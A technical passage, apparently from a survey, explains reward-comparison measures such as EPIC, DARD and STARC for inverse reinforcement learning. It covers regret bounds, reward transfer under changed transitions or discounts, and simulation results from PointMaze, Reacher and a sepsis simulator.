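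Gleave and colleagues remark that no reward distance can lower-bound regret in arbitrary environments, which appears to contradict STARC's completeness. They imagine an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. They say all policies then earn the same return, so regret is zero for any two rewards. This holds if rewards depend only on states. If a reward depended on the action, some policies would still earn more than others, but the example needs only one pair of rewards.

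Suppose a light is either green or red at every step, and R1 gives a reward of 1 for green while R2 gives a reward of 1 for red. In one environment, the light changes at random with equal probability and a button has no effect on it, so regret between the two rewards is zero. In another, the button controls the light, and the best policy for each reward is the worst for the other. A distance that gives the same number for both environments has to be zero to satisfy a lower bound on regret in the first and above zero to satisfy an upper bound in the second.

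STARC avoids the contradiction by computing a separate distance for each environment. The distance is zero when the button does nothing, because both canonical rewards are then zero, and it is as large as possible when the button works. Completeness is a claim about these separate distances, so it is consistent with the remark.

This approach has a drawback when a button barely works. Suppose that pressing it raises the chance of green from 50% to 51%. Pressing is better under R1 and leaving the button alone is better under R2, so the STARC distance jumps from zero to its maximum. Worst-case regret also jumps to 100%, because each player loses everything that the button can provide. But the players can gain or lose only one green light in a hundred steps. Someone deciding whether the disagreement is worth fixing would also want to know the return range.

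### Large constants and infinite spaces

The constant U can grow with the environment. For the music player with N songs, the distance is about 2/√N and the regret stays at 100%, so U is at least √N/2, which is 50 for 10,001 songs and 500 for a million. With a million songs, a developer would need a distance below 0.002 for soundness to guarantee anything about regret, and the proof does not establish how far below.

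L can also be very small. It depends partly on the diameter of the ball inside the polytope, which shrinks when the agent rarely visits some states or when its choices have little effect on where it goes. A large STARC distance might then guarantee only a small worst-case regret.

When the distance is large, completeness guarantees that some switch between two policies loses reward, but neither policy need be optimal. In Case 1, that switch is from an even mix of A and B to C, although both diners order A. For optimal-policy regret, the theorems therefore show that a small enough distance rules out a large loss, but not that a large distance implies any loss.

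The proofs by Skalse and colleagues rely in several places on there being finitely many states and actions. In infinitely many dimensions, norms need not agree up to constant factors, and the polytope may no longer contain a ball. The music player example suggests how the guarantee could fail, since √N/2 has no upper limit as the catalogue grows. Skalse and colleagues leave extending the theorems to continuous environments to future work.

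EPIC's continuous bound relies on a Lipschitz assumption, which requires similar songs to have similar rewards. This would exclude an isolated song whose reward differs sharply from those of similar songs. A song worth 2 would have neighbours worth nearly 2, and the distance would reflect all of them. The assumption helps less when songs differ in many respects, because the neighbours then make up a much smaller share of the catalogue. Rewards with sudden jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a goal, do not satisfy it.

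### Low error on the training data

Skalse and colleagues argue that measuring a learned reward's average error on held-out data, as engineers often do, tests its accuracy only on the kind of behaviour in the data. Optimising the reward changes the agent's behaviour and may lead it to situations where the reward is inaccurate.

One of the inequalities in EPIC's proof makes the objection quantitative. Before any canonicalisation, it gives

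J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ 2K · (average absolute error) / (1 − γ),

where the average is over the data and K compares the data with the two optimal policies. Suppose a record of the commuter's life includes a drive on one morning in 10,000. A learned reward is exactly right about everything except driving, which it values at 20 when the true value is 3. Half the recorded moves are trips home, so the average error is 17/20,000 = 0.00085 per move. The best policy under the learned reward is to drive every day, and the commuter loses her entire return range.

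K is 20,000 here because the new policy always chooses a move that makes up only one part in 20,000 of the data. The inequality then allows a loss of 340, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. To guarantee a loss below 1% of her return range, the average error would have to be under 0.0000007, less than a thousandth of its current value.

If every move appears in the data, K is finite, so enough accuracy gives a guarantee. The rarest move determines how much accuracy is needed, and no finite K exists if an optimal policy makes a move that is missing from the data. A reward distance computed over the same data has the same weakness, because an error about driving would hardly change it. Broader coverage reduces K but requires reliable reward values for behaviour that people rarely or never demonstrate.

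## What happens when the environment changes

The guarantees in the previous section apply to one environment, with one transition function and one discount. Engineers often want to use an inferred reward in a different environment, for example when they record drivers on a test track and then train a car for city streets. Two rewards that agree perfectly in the original environment can disagree in the new one, and some measures do not predict this.

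### A new timetable

Anna and Ben take the same bus, which is late one day in five. Anna gets a reward of 8 from riding the bus, whether or not it is late, 6 from walking and 3 from driving. Ben gets 9.8 from the bus, 6 from walking and 3 from driving, but he also gets −10 on the trip home after a late arrival. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bus is worth 9.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 8 to Ben too, so he and Anna rank all policies the same way. The worst-case regret between their rewards is therefore zero, and so is any STARC distance.

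Then the bus starts running late every other day. It is still worth 8 to Anna, but to Ben it is now worth 9.8 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 5.3, less than the walk. Anna would lose 40% of her return range by walking with Ben, and Ben would lose 23% of his by taking the bus with Anna. The STARC distance (computed with VAL and a random policy, then halved so that it ranges from 0 to 1) rises from 0 to 0.31.

Potential shaping alone could not have caused this because, as the first section explained, it is the only additive change that is safe under every transition function. With a potential of 10 at the desk after a late arrival, shaping would add 9 to each late bus ride and subtract 10 from the trip home, which would cancel under any timetable. Ben instead gets the average of that bonus, 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, on every ride. Replacing a bonus with its average is S'-redistribution, and this average is correct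 only for the old timetable.

This is easy to miss because in much of the theory of inverse reinforcement learning, rewards are functions of the state and action only. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the shaping changes of an environment as all functions of the form v(s) − γE[v(S')]. The expectation depends on the transitions, so each environment has its own set of shaping changes. Anna's and Ben's rewards still count as the same under a theorem of this type, where data identify a reward "up to potential shaping".

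EPIC does not depend on the timetable, so it can distinguish Anna from Ben before the timetable changes. With all conceivable moves weighted equally, the EPIC distance between them is 0.32 under either timetable. If the distance between two rewards is zero over all conceivable moves, they differ only by shaping and scale, so they rank policies identically under every transition function with the same discount. A positive distance is harder to interpret because it does not show which change in the environment would expose the difference, and for some pairs of rewards no change would.

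STARC, by contrast, gives a reliable answer, but only for the transition function the analyst supplies. An analyst with a list of likely changes, such as a slippery floor or a biased coin, can compute a STARC distance for each. DARD also uses a transition model, but it leaves S'-redistribution in place, so it too separates Anna from Ben (0.63, with equal weight on the possible moves). However, DARD leaves out most moves that its model rules out, so a change that makes those moves possible could expose a disagreement that the DARD distance did not reflect.

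### A new discount or a new starting point

EPIC's protection does not extend to the discount. Suppose somebody shapes a reward using the discount γ₁, and an agent then uses γ₂. The added term is

γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s').

The part in square brackets is harmless under γ₂, but the rest is a real bonus or penalty for reaching s'.

For example, a modified reward could add 270 to Anna's original reward for each late bus ride and subtract 300 from the trip home that follows. Under a discount of 0.9 the two changes cancel, and the EPIC distance between the two rewards is zero. Under a discount of 0.95 the penalty is worth 285 when she boards the bus, so each late ride is worth 15 less to her. On the old timetable this lowers the average value of the bus from 8 to 5, and she walks. The analyst has to recompute the distance with the new discount to detect the problem.

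New starting states are less of a problem for reward distances. Scaling, shaping and S'-redistribution are harmless wherever the agent starts, but regret usually counts only what happens from the usual starting states. Suppose two rewards match on every choice at home but differ at a friend's flat, where one gives 5 for the tram, 3 for cycling and 1 for a taxi, and the other gives 1, 3 and 5. If someone always starts at home and never visits the flat, her regret is zero. If she wakes up at the flat one day and follows the wrong reward, she gets 1 instead of 5. The halved STARC distance between the two rewards, with equal weight on every state, is 0.62. A distance computed only from records of mornings at home would be zero, like the regret.

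### How much a small change can matter

Skalse and Abate prove that even a small change in the environment can cause a large disagreement between rewards that fit the same policy. Their theorem covers every behavioural model that S'-redistribution does not affect, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational behaviour. If the new transition function differs from the old one at all, the rewards that fit a given policy include pairs whose STARC distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum. The same is true of any change in the discount, unless the agent's actions never affect where it goes next.

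The commuter from the first section, who gets 10 for an on-time bus and 0 for a late one, illustrates the proof. If we add M to the reward for an on-time bus and subtract 4M from the reward for a late one, the average reward for taking the bus stays the same when the bus is on time 80% of the time. When it is on time 79% of the time, the average changes by 0.79M − 0.84M = −0.05M. The average is then −42.1 with M = 1,000 and 57.9 with M = −1,000, while the rewards for walking and driving are still 6 and 3. The halved STARC distance between these two reward functions is 0 when the bus is on time 80% of the time and over 0.99 when it is on time 79% of the time.

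This example depends on rewards in the thousands, although single-digit rewards explain the behaviour equally well. Most algorithms limit or penalise large values, so they would not choose such rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume a bounded set of rewards and measure the loss in absolute terms. They prove that, under suitable conditions, a reward learned from one expert transfers to small changes in the transitions. For the commuter, if M must lie between −20 and 20, the shift to 79% changes the value of the bus by at most 1.1, so she still prefers it to walking.

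The two results are therefore compatible, but the guarantee comes from the limit on the size of the rewards, and we cannot tell from behaviour in the old environment whether that limit is right.

### Observing behaviour in several environments

More environments provide the missing evidence. Cao and colleagues study agents who maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, which gives every action some probability. They prove that a reward fits such an agent's policy π exactly when

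r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(S')],

where λ is the size of the bonus and v is any function of states. Anna's world has three states and three actions, so her reward consists of nine numbers. Her action probabilities provide six independent ones, since they add up to 1 in each state. The other three are the values of v, which her behaviour does not reveal.

A second environment gives a second equation for the same reward, with its own policy and v. If the two environments differ enough, only one reward satisfies both equations, apart from an added constant. Using two different discounts in the same environment can also be enough. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows both policies exactly, along with the transitions, the discounts and λ, and that the reward is the same in both cases.

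Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a computable test for whether two environments differ enough. They stack the matrices I − γT for every action in both environments, where T contains the transition probabilities. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1.

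With three states, the rank must be 5, but for the old and new bus timetables it is only 4. Behaviour under the two timetables is enough to tell Anna from Ben, because he starts walking when the bus gets worse. We still cannot separate the value of being at a desk from the value of being at home, because every trip from home ends at a desk under both timetables. Adding a record from a winter when the car often fails to start, leaving its driver at home, would let us separate them. Two discounts on the same timetable would not be enough either, because the actions in this small world lead to too few different outcomes.

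The remaining ambiguity does not matter if only the timetable changes again, because every trip from home will still end at a desk. More generally, Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which a reward that fits two experts produces an optimal policy in a third environment, even if the reward itself remains uncertain.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward in worlds with a variable that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather or the stock market. Anna may love or hate rain, but if she can do nothing about it, her choices need not reveal which. They also show that restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features makes it easier to identify.

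An experimenter who controls the environment can change it deliberately instead of waiting for it to change. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers someone who can rearrange a maze and watch the same agent again. If the experimenter can design the mazes freely, a small number of them is enough to remove all the ambiguity that any experiment could remove. If the choice of mazes is limited, a simple greedy method for choosing a fixed number of them gives close to the most information possible.

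### Environments that are almost the same

The rank condition either holds or fails, which can mislead an observer who has only a sample of behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, 0 and 1, where the true reward is 1 per step in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the agent goes to state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it to 0.25 + β.

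The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But if β is tiny, the agent's choices hardly matter in either environment, so it acts almost at random. The negative of the true reward then fits both records of its behavior almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions matter much more, a policy trained on this negated reward has a regret of about 4.81 under the true reward, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step totals 10.

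Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the rank with the principal angles between the two environments' subspaces of shaping changes, which measure how close the subspaces come to overlapping. Both subspaces contain the constants, so the useful angles are those between the remaining directions. If such an angle is small, some change to the reward is almost undetectable in both environments, and a small sampling error can lead to a large error in that direction. In the example, the angle goes to zero as β does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the learned reward transfers to any transition function with limited regret if the two environments are far enough apart by this measure and the reward fits both experts closely enough.

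Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar idea to decide where to collect data. Their learner chooses from a fixed list of environments, which might differ, for example, in the friction of an object that a robot has to move. It first requests demonstrations in each environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it picks the environment where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

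The paper measures success by the largest regret in any environment on the list, which partly answers the objection that regret covers only one environment. It proves that this regret falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, at a rate that does not depend on the length of the list. In the experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows how randomly the expert acts. If the expert does not fit the assumed model, an extra error remains, in proportion to how suboptimal the expert is.

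### When the exact reward is unnecessary

This effort is unnecessary if the environment will stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that all rewards that fit the same noisy behaviour then agree on the difference in value between any two policies. The simplest of these rewards is the logarithm of each action's probability. If Anna and Ben both act noisily, this reward is the same for both of them, and it ranks the bus first, then walking, then driving. Under the new timetable it still ranks the bus first, which is right for Anna but wrong for Ben.

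The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's choices follow the softmax formula, with independent random shocks of a known size.
- Every action has a positive probability in every state that the data cover. Someone who never drives does not satisfy this.
- Moves from the recorded states do not lead to states outside the data.
- The transitions and the discount are the same for the data and for the comparison.

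The softmax assumption is hard to test because every policy that gives each action a positive probability can be fitted by some reward. The method will therefore produce a reward even for a person who chooses in a completely different way, and that reward may not describe what the person wants.

Recovering the exact reward matters when the transitions or discount will change, or when someone wants to interpret the reward itself. With data from only one environment, the analyst must add an assumption to choose among the compatible rewards. A common one fixes the reward of an "anchor" action, such as giving a patient no treatment. In the bus example, an analyst might assume that going home is always worth 0. This gives the right reward for Anna but the wrong one for Ben, because he dislikes going home late, which the assumption rules out.

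In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of such a choice in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 combinations of treatments. The source environment, where the expert acts, and the target environment, where the new policy will act, differed in their transitions, in their discounts and in how randomly a policy should act. They had 2,500 expert episodes from the source and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the target, each 20 steps long, and averaged the results over 10 datasets with 10 training runs each.

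One method, Modular, estimated the reward and then used it to find a policy for the target. Coupled solved both problems together, so that errors in fitting the source data had less effect on the target policy. Coupled-Offset started from the Modular solution and learned a joint correction to it. The table shows the results for the least random target policy. Reward error is the mean squared difference between the estimated and true rewards in the source data, after fixing the reward for no treatment.

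| Method | Reward error in the source | Regret in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 5.63 | 0.171 |
| Coupled | 4.76 | 0.168 |
| Coupled-Offset | 18.62 | 0.168 |

Coupled-Offset had more than three times the reward error of Modular, but slightly less regret. The same was true for the two target policies that were more random. Hao and colleagues attribute the large reward error to the anchor. Their methods calculate each treatment's reward by subtracting an estimate for no treatment, so an error in that estimate affects the rewards of all the treatments in a state. Reward error here is not a canonicalised distance, and the results come from a single simulator. Still, choosing a method by reward error would have ruled out one of the two methods with the lowest regret.

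### Two datasets analysed with different settings

An analyst can also start with the wrong environment, by assuming a discount or transition function that differs from the one that generated the data. Skalse and Abate prove that for the standard behavioural models, even the slightest error of this kind rules out any guarantee that the inferred reward is within a STARC distance of 0.5 of the true one. The two diners who agreed on their favourite dish but disagreed about the other two were 0.5 apart.

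The analyst may also use the wrong discount to measure the distance. By the earlier theorem, two people can behave identically under their real discount even though their rewards are almost 1 apart under the assumed one. The algorithm is given the same behaviour for both people, so it infers the same reward for both. By the triangle inequality, that reward must be about 0.5 or more from at least one of the true rewards. This is a worst case that may require very large rewards, so it does not show that a typical error is this big.

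Moderate rewards can still produce a misleading comparison. Suppose a rat chooses equally often between a small treat now and a large treat three steps later. A laboratory that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 per step will infer that the large treat is worth 1/0.9³, or about 1.4 times as much as the small one. A laboratory that assumes 0.5 will infer that it is worth 8 times as much. If the laboratories compare these rewards, they will find a difference in preferences even though both rewards were inferred from the same rat.

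Using the same discount for both analyses removes this difference. But the analyst should not use the same settings for datasets whose environments differed. The commuter from the first section takes the bus under the old timetable and walks under the new one. One reward explains both months if each analysis uses that month's timetable, but if both use the old one, she appears to have come to prefer walking.

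A sensible approach is to use the measured transitions for each dataset and a common value for anything guessed, such as the discount, and then repeat the comparison with several discounts. Analysing one dataset twice with different discounts also gives a baseline, because any distance between the two inferred rewards comes from the discount alone. If the distance between two animals' inferred rewards is no larger than this baseline, the data are little evidence that the animals want different things.

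## Simulations in which the true reward is known

The regret bounds for EPIC and STARC contain constants that can be very large, so they don't establish how closely distance and regret agree for ordinary rewards. Researchers have tested this in simulations where they wrote the true reward. They can compute another reward's distance from the true one, train a policy on that reward, and measure the policy's regret under the true reward.

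### Random rewards in random environments

Skalse and colleagues randomly generated 192 small environments, each with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. An action typically led to one of about five states, with almost no chance of reaching the other 27. In each environment they drew 16 pairs of rewards, with a separate random value for each of the 4,096 combinations of state, action and next state. They multiplied most of the rewards by a random factor, added a constant to some, and applied random shaping to about half. In about a fifth of the rewards, they set all but the largest values to zero.

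Two rewards drawn this way are almost always uncorrelated, so a test of such pairs would contain hardly any small distances. To get closer pairs, Skalse and colleagues interpolated from the first reward to the second in 16 equal steps and compared the first reward with the blend at each step. This gave 192 × 16 × 16 = 49,152 comparisons. For each comparison, they found an optimal policy for each reward, normalised the regret in each direction by the return range, and averaged the two.

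They then calculated how well 222 distances correlated with this regret (their count of 223 includes regret itself). The Euclidean distance between the raw rewards had a correlation of 0.304. Dividing each reward by its L2 norm before measuring the distance raised this to 0.618. Removing shaping as well, as EPIC does, raised it to 0.778, and VAL, which also removes S'-redistribution, reached 0.856. The size of each improvement depends partly on how often the random generator had rescaled or shaped the rewards.

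The other distances used different norms to normalise the rewards and to measure the distance between them. Some of these norms weight each move by its probability. The table omits distances computed without normalisation, none of which had a correlation above 0.333.

| Canonicalisation | L2 norm for both steps | Best choice of norms | Worst choice of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
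| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| VALPotential | 0.782 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

With the same norms, VAL did better than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 cases. But the choice of norms can matter more than the choice of canonicalisation. DARD with its best norms did slightly better than VAL with L2. VALPotential, which removes only shaping, scored highest. VAL's best score, 0.873, came from using L1 for both steps. Even then, a straight line through the distances accounts for only about 76% of the variation in regret, compared with 61% for EPIC in its original form.

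EPIC's canonicalisation fell to 0.052 when the normalisation norm gave almost no weight to impossible moves and the distance norm gave them full weight. The sparse rewards probably explain much of this. Each has only five or six non-zero values, and in about four cases out of ten, none of these values belongs to a move that is likely to happen. The normalisation norm is then tiny, so dividing by it inflates the values on impossible moves and makes the measured distance enormous.

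VAL avoids this problem because its canonical reward does not depend on the next state, so including impossible moves adds no information. For the same reason, weighting the L1 or L2 norm by transition probabilities makes no difference for VAL.

### What the random test favours

Skalse and colleagues write in their introduction that STARC metrics can correlate much more tightly with worst-case regret than EPIC and DARD do. But this experiment measured regret only for optimal policies, so it doesn't test soundness or completeness, or show which distance best predicts worst-case regret.

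The blending also makes the test easier for EPIC. About 84% of the moves that EPIC weights equally are practically impossible in these environments, yet EPIC has a correlation of 0.778 with regret. This is because each blend mixes the two original rewards in the same proportion for every move, so impossible moves are almost as informative about the blend as possible ones. For example, a blend halfway between two random rewards of the same size has a correlation of about 0.71 with the first reward, both on possible moves and on impossible ones.

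Learned rewards need not have this regularity, which may be why DARD, a distance meant for them, hardly improved on EPIC here.

VAL had a different kind of advantage. The random generator gave each possible next state its own reward, so the rewards differed a lot in ways that S'-redistribution removes. This advantage would disappear in a deterministic environment if the distance were computed only over possible transitions.

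### Distances that should be zero

Shaping a reward gives a pair whose true distance is known to be zero. Gleave and colleagues used such pairs in PointMass, where an agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the middle. One reward gives feedback only near the middle, and a shaped version also gives feedback along the way. The EPIC distance between the two was less than 0.001. For equivalent rewards in this environment, NPEC gave a distance of 0.58 because its search failed to find the nearest equivalent reward. Episode return correlation gave 0.56 because it is sensitive to shaping when the starting position varies, as it did here.

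In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, some rewards were for running and others for backflips, either forwards or backwards. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between any running reward and any backflip reward, as if they were unrelated, even when both were for moving in the same direction. Episode return correlation gave smaller distances for those same-direction pairs.

For 25 comparisons among five PointMass rewards, the running times were:

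- EPIC took just under two hours, or 17 seconds with fewer samples. The quick version's 95% confidence intervals were at most 0.023 wide.
- Episode return correlation took 23 minutes.
- NPEC took over eight hours.
- Training policies, with three runs per reward, would have taken about four hours.

The full version of EPIC was faster than training but looked up reward values about a billion times, compared with 75 million times for training and 17 million for the quick version of EPIC. The number of lookups matters if each one is slow or costs money.

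Skalse and colleagues tested VAL in Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. They compared the original reward with four others, using the L2 norm, so distances could range from 0 to 2.

| Second reward | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| The original with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| The original with a second, less important target | Small | 1.26 |
| A random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
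| The negative of the original | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the right order, but their values are inaccurate. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too high because the calculation adds up absolute values, which makes all noise positive. That doesn't explain why the last estimate is too low. Independent errors in the two canonical rewards would explain both, because they weaken any correlation, positive or negative, and so move every distance towards 1.41. The reward with a second target was badly affected. It was estimated to be closer to the random reward than to the shaped copy, although Skalse and colleagues expected it to be similar to the original.

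In another version of Reacher, Wulfe and colleagues found that EPIC and DARD both gave a distance of 0.00 between the true reward and a shaped copy. They used a different potential, so the comparison isn't exact. But the neural network that VAL needs for each reward is a likely source of its extra error.

An analyst without a true reward can still measure this kind of error by applying random shaping to one of her inferred rewards and computing the distance between the shaped and unshaped versions. If that distance is 0.9, as in Reacher, then a distance of 0.9 between two different inferred rewards is no evidence that they disagree.

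### Learned rewards in a maze

Blended and hand-written rewards may not have the same errors as learned ones, so Gleave and colleagues also trained four reward models in PointMaze, where an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. The first learned from the true reward of each move, and the second from comparisons between short trajectories. The other two used AIRL, the adversarial method, to learn from an expert's behaviour. One could depend only on the state, while the other could also depend on the action.

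Gleave and colleagues measured each model's distance from the true reward in this maze. They then trained nine policies from scratch on each reward. They scored these policies by the true reward, both in the original maze and in a test maze with the wall in a different position. The distances below use a mixture of random and expert behaviour as the coverage distribution.

| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return in the training maze | Return in the test maze |
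|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

In the training maze, a larger distance always went with a lower return. The distances also separated the two good models from the two bad ones in the test maze, even though the test maze was not used to compute them. This is an advantage over testing a policy in the training maze, since a policy trained there runs straight into the wall in the test maze.

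The evidence that the distance can make finer distinctions between models is weak. None of the four finished models has a distance between 0.06 and 0.40, so the table cannot show where in that gap behaviour starts to go wrong. However, Gleave and colleagues also computed distance and regret at points during the reward models' training, and found that the two rose and fell together. The distance ranked the two good models in the wrong order for the test maze, where the preference model did better than the regression model.

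Training on the preference model even gave a higher return there than training on the true reward. The regret was −6.6 − (−5.0) = −1.6. Because it is negative, training on the true reward must have failed to find the best policy. The 95% confidence intervals for the two returns do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Two policies for one AIRL reward

AIRL trains a policy at the same time as the reward. In the training maze, the jointly trained policy had a return of −5.4 for the state-only model and −5.1 for the other model, about as good as policies trained on the true reward. Policies trained from scratch on the same two learned rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7. The state-only model's regret is therefore 0.2 when measured with the jointly trained policy and 22 when measured with the policy trained from scratch.

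Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards are reasonable for the moves the jointly trained policies make, but not for the different moves a new policy tries while it is learning. The definition of regret requires a policy that is optimal for the final reward. The jointly trained policy may not be, because it learned from a reward that kept changing. A policy trained from scratch on the final reward fits the definition better, if the training works.

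The jointly trained policy's low regret is the relevant number for someone who only wants to imitate the expert in the original maze. The EPIC distances of 0.40 and 0.89 would have been a warning to anyone who planned to reuse or interpret the reward.

### The Mirage reward and the choice of coverage

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to make their own measure fail. It is the same as the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it pays more than the real goal does. Policies trained on it had a return of −30.4, about as bad as the worse AIRL model. The EPIC distance depended on the behaviour that supplied the coverage:

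| Coverage | Regression | Preferences | AIRL, state only | AIRL, state and action | Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.036 | 0.069 | 0.572 | 0.776 | 0.017 |
| Expert | 0.034 | 0.100 | 0.520 | 0.930 | 0.00005 |
| Mixture | 0.026 | 0.057 | 0.404 | 0.894 | 0.397 |

With random actions, Mirage seemed to be the best of the five rewards. With expert coverage, its estimated distance from the true reward was no greater than the true reward's estimated distance from itself. The expert heads straight for the real goal, and an agent acting at random rarely gets around the wall, so neither provides much data about the false goal. The mixture switches between the two with a probability of 5% at each step. The expert's actions often take it past the wall, and random actions then lead it to the false goal often enough to affect the distance.

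Gleave and colleagues point out that testing a trained policy has the same limitation, because it shows only what happens on the moves the policy makes. The policy found the false goal during training in this maze, but in a larger maze it might not, and the regret would then look low.

The successful mixture also relied on an expert trained on the true reward. An analyst with two inferred rewards could instead mix policies trained on each, but training those policies is most of the work of measuring regret.

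The EPIC distances of the four learned models were less sensitive to coverage. EPIC ranked the models in the same order in all three rows of the table, and each model's distance changed by less than a factor of two. NPEC was far less stable. It placed the state-only AIRL model 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference model with random coverage, but only twice as far with expert coverage. For episode return correlation, the same ratio fell from 22 to 1.5.

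Gleave and colleagues then tried four deliberately bad choices of coverage. One kept the agent in a tiny square away from the goal, and another sent it to the corner opposite the goal. The other two drew the start and end of each move independently, which produced impossible moves. Their table shows that EPIC's ranking of the learned models changed under two of the four, the tiny square and the opposite corner, although their text says it changed under only one. In the square, the regression model's distance rose to 0.71, almost the same as the state-only AIRL model's. Mirage's distance stayed below 0.05 in all four.

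### Learned rewards on impossible moves

The maze results suggest that EPIC works well with learned rewards, but Wulfe and colleagues found otherwise in two environments. They used their version of Reacher and a task called Bouncing Balls, in which an agent has to reach a goal without hitting bouncing balls. They repeated every step five times, from collecting data to training policies.

One hand-written reward, Feasibility, equals the shaped true reward on possible moves and is random noise on impossible ones. Among the learned rewards, one regression model was trained only on moves from real episodes, and another was also trained on impossible moves. The table gives results for Reacher, first with coverage from random actions, then with coverage from an expert.

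| Reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 0.529; 0.221 | 0.000; 0.000 | 83.4 |
| Regression, including impossible moves | 0.027; 0.061 | 0.031; 0.130 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.182; 0.175 | 0.050; 0.184 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.165; 0.170 | 0.064; 0.251 | 32.8 |

Policies trained on the true reward had a return of 82.4, and only those trained on the preference model did much worse. Yet the preference model had a slightly smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than the ordinary regression model, under both kinds of coverage. Feasibility had a large EPIC distance, although the policies trained on it were excellent. Training the regression model on impossible moves sharply reduced its EPIC distance but barely changed its return, so its errors on those moves had raised the distance without much effect on behaviour.

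DARD correctly ranked the preference model last, but the distances barely reflect how much worse it is. With random coverage, its distance is only 0.014 larger than the regression model's, while its return is 60% lower. A safe threshold for one kind of coverage also can't be applied to the other, because a DARD distance of 0.184 goes with an excellent policy in one column, while 0.064 goes with a bad one in the other.

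In Bouncing Balls with random coverage, the EPIC distance was 0.690 for the regression model and 0.697 for the preference model. The DARD distances were 0.028 and 0.110. The returns were 12.0 and 10.8, so DARD again ranked the models correctly, with a clearer gap than EPIC. Wulfe and colleagues chose the reward models' inputs in this task to expose errors on impossible moves. One input was the squared distance between the start and end of a move, which becomes huge when an agent jumps across the scene. The test shows that EPIC can fail this way, but not how often it would fail with reward models that weren't designed to expose such errors.

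In Bouncing Balls, training on the true reward gave the lowest return, 9.6, while training on a shaped version of it gave 12.0. The two rewards are equivalent, but the shaped version was easier to learn from.

DARD also needs a model of the environment. When Wulfe and colleagues replaced the accurate model with one learned from data, most distances hardly changed. The exception was Reacher with expert coverage, where the distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143 for the regression reward model and from 0.251 to 0.210 for the preference reward model. Small errors in the predicted positions made the rewards look more alike than they were.

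### When nearby moves have similar rewards

Wulfe and colleagues demonstrated a weakness of DARD in the same PointMaze environment. DARD compares the reward for each move with the rewards for other moves the agent could make nearby. If these rewards are all almost the same, subtracting their average removes most of the useful information and leaves the noise.

Suppose a robot moves left or right along a one-metre track, one millimetre at a time, and its reward is minus its distance in metres from a goal at one end. A learned reward is correct except for a random error of plus or minus 0.01 on each move. The true reward varies by 1 across the whole track, so the errors have little effect on EPIC, which gives a distance of about 0.02. But from any one position, moving left or right changes the true reward by only 0.001. DARD compares rewards at this scale, where the errors are ten times larger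 than the true differences, and gives a distance of about 0.7, roughly what it would give for two unrelated rewards.

With a discount of 0.99, the best policy under the learned reward would still take the robot to within a few centimetres of the goal, because the benefit of getting closer adds up over many steps. The large DARD distance therefore wrongly indicates a bad policy. Many robots take small steps and have smooth rewards like these. Wulfe and colleagues advise using DARD only where at least some nearby moves have clearly different rewards.

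EPIC is therefore less reliable when the learned reward is inaccurate on impossible moves, while DARD is less reliable when the differences between neighbouring moves are smaller than the reward's errors. If the two measures disagree, an analyst can check which condition applies, for example by looking at how much the reward varies among the moves available from one state.

Nyanhongo and colleagues tested SRRD on records with most moves missing. In a gridworld and Bouncing Balls, they varied factors such as restrictions on movement and nonlinear rewards. They then tested it in larger environments, including the strategy game StarCraft II. They report that SRRD was more robust than the existing distances.

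### From a true reward to two inferred ones

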